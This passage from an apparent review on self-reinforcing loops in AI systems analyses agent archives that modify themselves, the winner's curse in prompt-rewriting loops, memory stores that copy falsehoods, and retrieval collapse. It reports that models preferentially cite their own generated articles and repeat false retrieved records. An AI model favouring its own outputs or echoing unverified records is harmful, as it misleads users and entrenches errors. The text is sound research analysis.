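An archive can discount agents with many offspring and still fill up with the descendants of one ancestor. When a childless agent produces a working child with the same score, the parent's weight halves, but the child adds a full weight, so the family's total rises by half. Later births add more weight. Among large families with equal scores, the chance of producing the next agent is roughly proportional to family size, as in Pólya's urn. If one family scores consistently higher, its share should grow towards 100%, like the share of a better colour in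 an urn with linear reinforcement.

This depends on children inheriting their parents' performance, which they appear to do in the published logs. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found that a 10-point difference between parents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, was associated with a difference of about 6.5 points between their children.

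Later systems vary the rule. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent's chance of becoming a parent still rises with its performance and falls with its number of working children. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It then draws a plausible success rate for each clade from a probability distribution based on those results, and uses the draws to choose which agent to modify. This directly reinforces successful clades, but a clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it can still be selected.

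*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) adds a model judge that compares agents before their tests have finished. This saves time, but it also lets the judge's errors influence which families of agents grow.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with three simpler versions. The table shows the best score each one reached on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

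| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modify the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The initial agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row comes closest to testing lock-in, since a search that always builds on the highest-scoring agent could get stuck. But this version drops both the random choice of parents and the discount for children, so the comparison can't show whether the discount matters. The last row doesn't test lock-in, because every working agent replaces its parent whether or not it scores higher.

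Chance also makes the SWE-bench gaps hard to interpret. Rong He simulated the full system with modifications that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. Selection alone raised the median best score to 51%, and 90% of the simulated runs finished between 37% and 65%. Single runs at 50% and 39.7% both fall within that range. The Polyglot evidence is stronger because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the single runs of the other versions.

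Other evidence also suggests that the real modifications were random, though the simulation doesn't prove it. A typical modification in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. In 12 of 145 modifications across six runs, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the change. The expected number was 16.4 if the choice of task made no difference.

Success would also reinforce itself if better agents made better modifications, and Zhang and colleagues designed the system with that in mind. Rong He found no sign of this effect. The average change in score did not rise with the parent's quality, and it fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. Self-modification did help by producing more working agents, and so more candidates for selection. About 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when agents modified themselves, compared with 33% when the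 initial agent made every change.

### Keeping the prompt that scores best

Selecting the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates progress. Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The initial agent scored about 14% on both, so the larger benchmark was probably not much harder. Some of the best agent's lead must have come from luck on those 50 tasks.

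*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) analyses this effect in a simpler loop. A model writes four new versions of its own instructions. The program scores each on a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the best new version replaces the current one, called the incumbent, if it scores higher.

Their selection model treats a rewrite's measured gain as the sum of three parts:

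- the true gain, which varies between rewrites with standard deviation s;
- an error shared by all the rewrites, because they face the same incumbent and the same questions;
- an error specific to each rewrite, with standard deviation e.

If the questions are new, the error shared by all the rewrites is zero on average. The best of four rewrites then beats the average measured gain by about 1.03·√(s² + e²) on average, where s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true gains and e is the standard deviation of their individual measurement errors. Only a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that advantage is expected to be real. The rest is measurement error that happened to favor the selected rewrite, an effect known as the winner's curse.

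Suppose the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, s is 3 points, and e is 5.6 points with 16 questions or 1.4 points with 256. The best-scoring rewrite would then have these average gains:

| Questions | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +1.5 points | −3.5 points |
| 256 | −1.6 points | −2.2 points |

A program that scores each rewritten prompt on 16 questions would often accept a harmful rewrite and record an improvement. An average loss of 5 points per rewrite is realistic. When Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones did. The average later rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

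Reusing the same questions adds another effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60% happens to get 12 of the 16 questions right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% needs 13 to replace it, and has only about a 25% chance of getting them if it doesn't share the incumbent's luck. The incumbent's advantage lasts as long as the program keeps using the same questions, but it doesn't grow with each win, as a leading colour's does in a nonlinear urn.

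Hu and Tang ran a preregistered study with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. The final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The larger test set also led to better instructions for classifying questions, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it brought no clear improvement in mathematics.

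The data are consistent with lock-in but don't show that it is the cause. When a rewrite replaced an incumbent that had won an earlier comparison, the gain measured with 16 questions was 5.2 points too high, less than the 9.7 points predicted by the model for new questions. A lucky incumbent would produce this gap, because its inflated score lowers the measured gain of every challenger. But the size of the gap also depends on how much of that luck the new version shares, which the analysis doesn't measure separately.

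It is also unclear how many good rewrites a lucky incumbent prevented from being selected. Among late rewrites, 14% had true gains of at most 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and almost none beat the incumbent. Drawing new questions in every generation would remove the incumbent's earlier luck from the comparison. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, and the final gain did not improve.

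Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help over whole runs either. One rule chose the best rewrite on half the questions and required it to win again on the other half. Runs using this rule ended an average of 1.6 points below runs that kept whatever scored higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

This exaggeration also occurs in other systems. GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts, reported a gain of 38.8 points on question classification when it had 16 validation questions, but the true gain was 19.2 points. In mathematics, it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse.

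Developers can correct the reported gain more easily than they can correct the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The estimate is still too imprecise to detect an improvement of a few points.

### A memory that the agent writes for itself

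Many agents save their conclusions and retrieve them later. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced this to a loop that is almost exactly an urn model. The store starts with ten records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue, some of which give a false figure. At each step, the program retrieves eight records at random, the model answers a question about the fact, and the program adds the answer to the store. The program repeats this 150 times and never deletes a record.

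Chen and colleagues measured how often a model gives a false answer for each number of false records retrieved, from 0 to 8. They call the result the copy function. Averaging it over the possible samples of retrieved records gives the loop's urn function, which here is the chance that the next record is false, given the store's current share of false records.

They ran five models 44 times each, starting with nine false records out of ten. Of the 220 runs, 39 ended with mostly true records, 173 with mostly false ones, and eight in between, with about 31% to 51% false. The false share could not exceed 159 out of 160 because the one true record always remained, and several runs came within two records of that limit.

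Almost no runs end in the middle of the range because the models copy what they retrieve. In a simulation where the reader instead gave false answers 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false.

Chen and colleagues tested whether copying was enough to explain the outcomes by replacing each model with its measured copy function and simulating the loop. The table shows how often the false records ended up in the majority.

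| Model | Real runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 73% | 81% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 70% | 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 82% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% |

The agreement is good, but it depends on measuring the copy function on enough topics. A version measured on three topics predicted 9% for Gemma instead of 68%. When measured on many more topics, the function also worked on topics outside that set, with predictions only 15% to 16% less accurate.

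The match doesn't show that early luck decided the outcomes. If random retrieval in a small store drove the split, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have reduced the spread of outcomes by a factor of about 2.8, but it fell by a factor of only 1.07. Each run's random seed also determined its invented topic, and Chen and colleagues found that the topic accounted for much of the variation. Models probably copy false figures more readily on some topics than on others, which would mean that many runs were heading for one extreme from the start. The experiment is therefore better evidence of reinforcement than of lock-in by early luck.

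Chen and colleagues then used 36 real facts about capital cities, with another capital as the false answer. If a small share x of the records is false, a sample of eight contains a false one with probability of about 8x. A rare falsehood should therefore spread only if the model copies a lone false record more than one time in eight. This threshold gave the right direction of change in 353 of 360 runs that started with 10% false records. Because copying is measured during the same runs, this result is more a check that the urn model describes the loop than a forecast.

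The models were less likely to repeat a falsehood when they already knew the fact well. When all eight retrieved records were false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Tests that use invented facts therefore exaggerate the risk, because models have no prior knowledge of them.

One safeguard is a consistency gate, which saves an answer only if it agrees with the current majority. The gate helped or made no difference when most records started out true. When most started out false, it rejected the corrections and admitted the falsehood, and every model's store ended about 99% false. Like a majority-vote reward, the gate fails because it uses the current majority to filter the answers that could change that majority.

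True records reduce the false share of a store more when they are added early, because adding one to a store of n records multiplies that share by n/(n + 1). Fifteen true records added to a store of ten reduce the false share by 60%, but the same fifteen added to a store of 145 reduce it by only 9%. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of timing by replacing 15 of the 150 answers with verified ones. False records ended up in the majority in 20% of runs when the verified answers came first, 33% when they were evenly spaced and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% when there were none. These figures come from 15 runs per schedule, but a repeat with 220 gave the same ranking. With 45 verified answers, the figures were 7% when they came first and 47% when they came last, the same as with no verified answers.

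The store keeps every true record, so the correct information is still there after a wrong answer. When at least half of the records in a store were false, at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 38 percentage points more likely than a correct answer on a single attempt. A store that deletes or overwrites records could lose the true ones.

All these results assume random retrieval, but many real systems rank records by similarity to the question. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on a smaller set of models. The table shows how often false records ended up in the majority.

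| Records retrieved | Start with 10% false | Start with 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at random | 53% | 93% |
| One at random | 0% | 100% |
| The eight most similar to the question | 3% | 100% |

Pólya's urn predicts the second row. If the model copies the one record it sees, a falsehood that starts with one record in ten has a 0.2% chance of ending up in the majority. When the model saw eight records, the same falsehood ended up in the majority about half the time, so a few false records must have influenced the answers out of proportion to their number.

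Ranking prevented this by almost entirely stopping new answers from influencing later ones. In one check, it returned the same eight records on 59 steps in a row, so new answers were saved but had no effect. The ranking couldn't favour true records, because the question contains no figure to compare with the answers. A store that started mostly true or mostly false therefore stayed that way.

### Retrieving self-written articles

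Ranking has a different effect when new documents look more relevant than old ones. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated a web that fills up with a model's own writing. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search finds. The model answered a question, such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", ten times from real web pages. They then turned one or more answers into articles, added them to the sources and asked the question again.

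Most of the questions had no single right answer, so the experiment measured variety rather than accuracy. For questions that compare named things, such as products or people, Druck and Smith counted a simulation as collapsed when all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, they counted it as collapsed when every pair of answers they checked were paraphrases of each other. By these criteria, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) collapsed. A control without self-written articles did not collapse.

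One article was often enough to start the process. In a version with GPT-5.2 Chat that replaced one source per round, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed after the first replacement, compared with 29% when the program replaced every source at once. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions.

The model cited 39% of the self-written articles available to it, compared with 9% of the original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7% of those classified as human-written. Better writing explains only part of the gap, because among sources with top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the model still cited 38% of its own and 13% of the originals. Druck and Smith suggest that this is the same self-preference seen in models used as judges, but they couldn't tell whether the model favoured its own style or its own conclusions.

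In network-growth terms, the new articles have higher fitness, which lets them overtake earlier sources. But each one repeats an answer the model has already given, so they mostly strengthen the early favourites. Of the names that appeared in every answer at the start, only 7% to 10% disappeared. Chance had more influence on which of the less common names remained. Nine runs of the Twitch question started from the same pages and ended with different lists of streamers.

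The most realistic version kept all the original pages and added one new article per round to a searchable collection. Between 74% and 83% of questions still collapsed. The search tool returned self-written articles more often than their share of the collection would suggest, perhaps because they answer the question directly. In Chen and colleagues' store, by contrast, true and false records had the same form, and ranking kept returning the same ones. Similarity search can therefore weaken or strengthen the feedback, depending on whether new outputs rank above old ones.

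None of these simulations added new human-written pages as they ran. In plain retraining, even a small, steady supply of outside data preserves much of the variety. On the web, new human-written pages would help only if the search retrieved them and the model used them, and the citation rates suggest that a model would often use its own pages instead.
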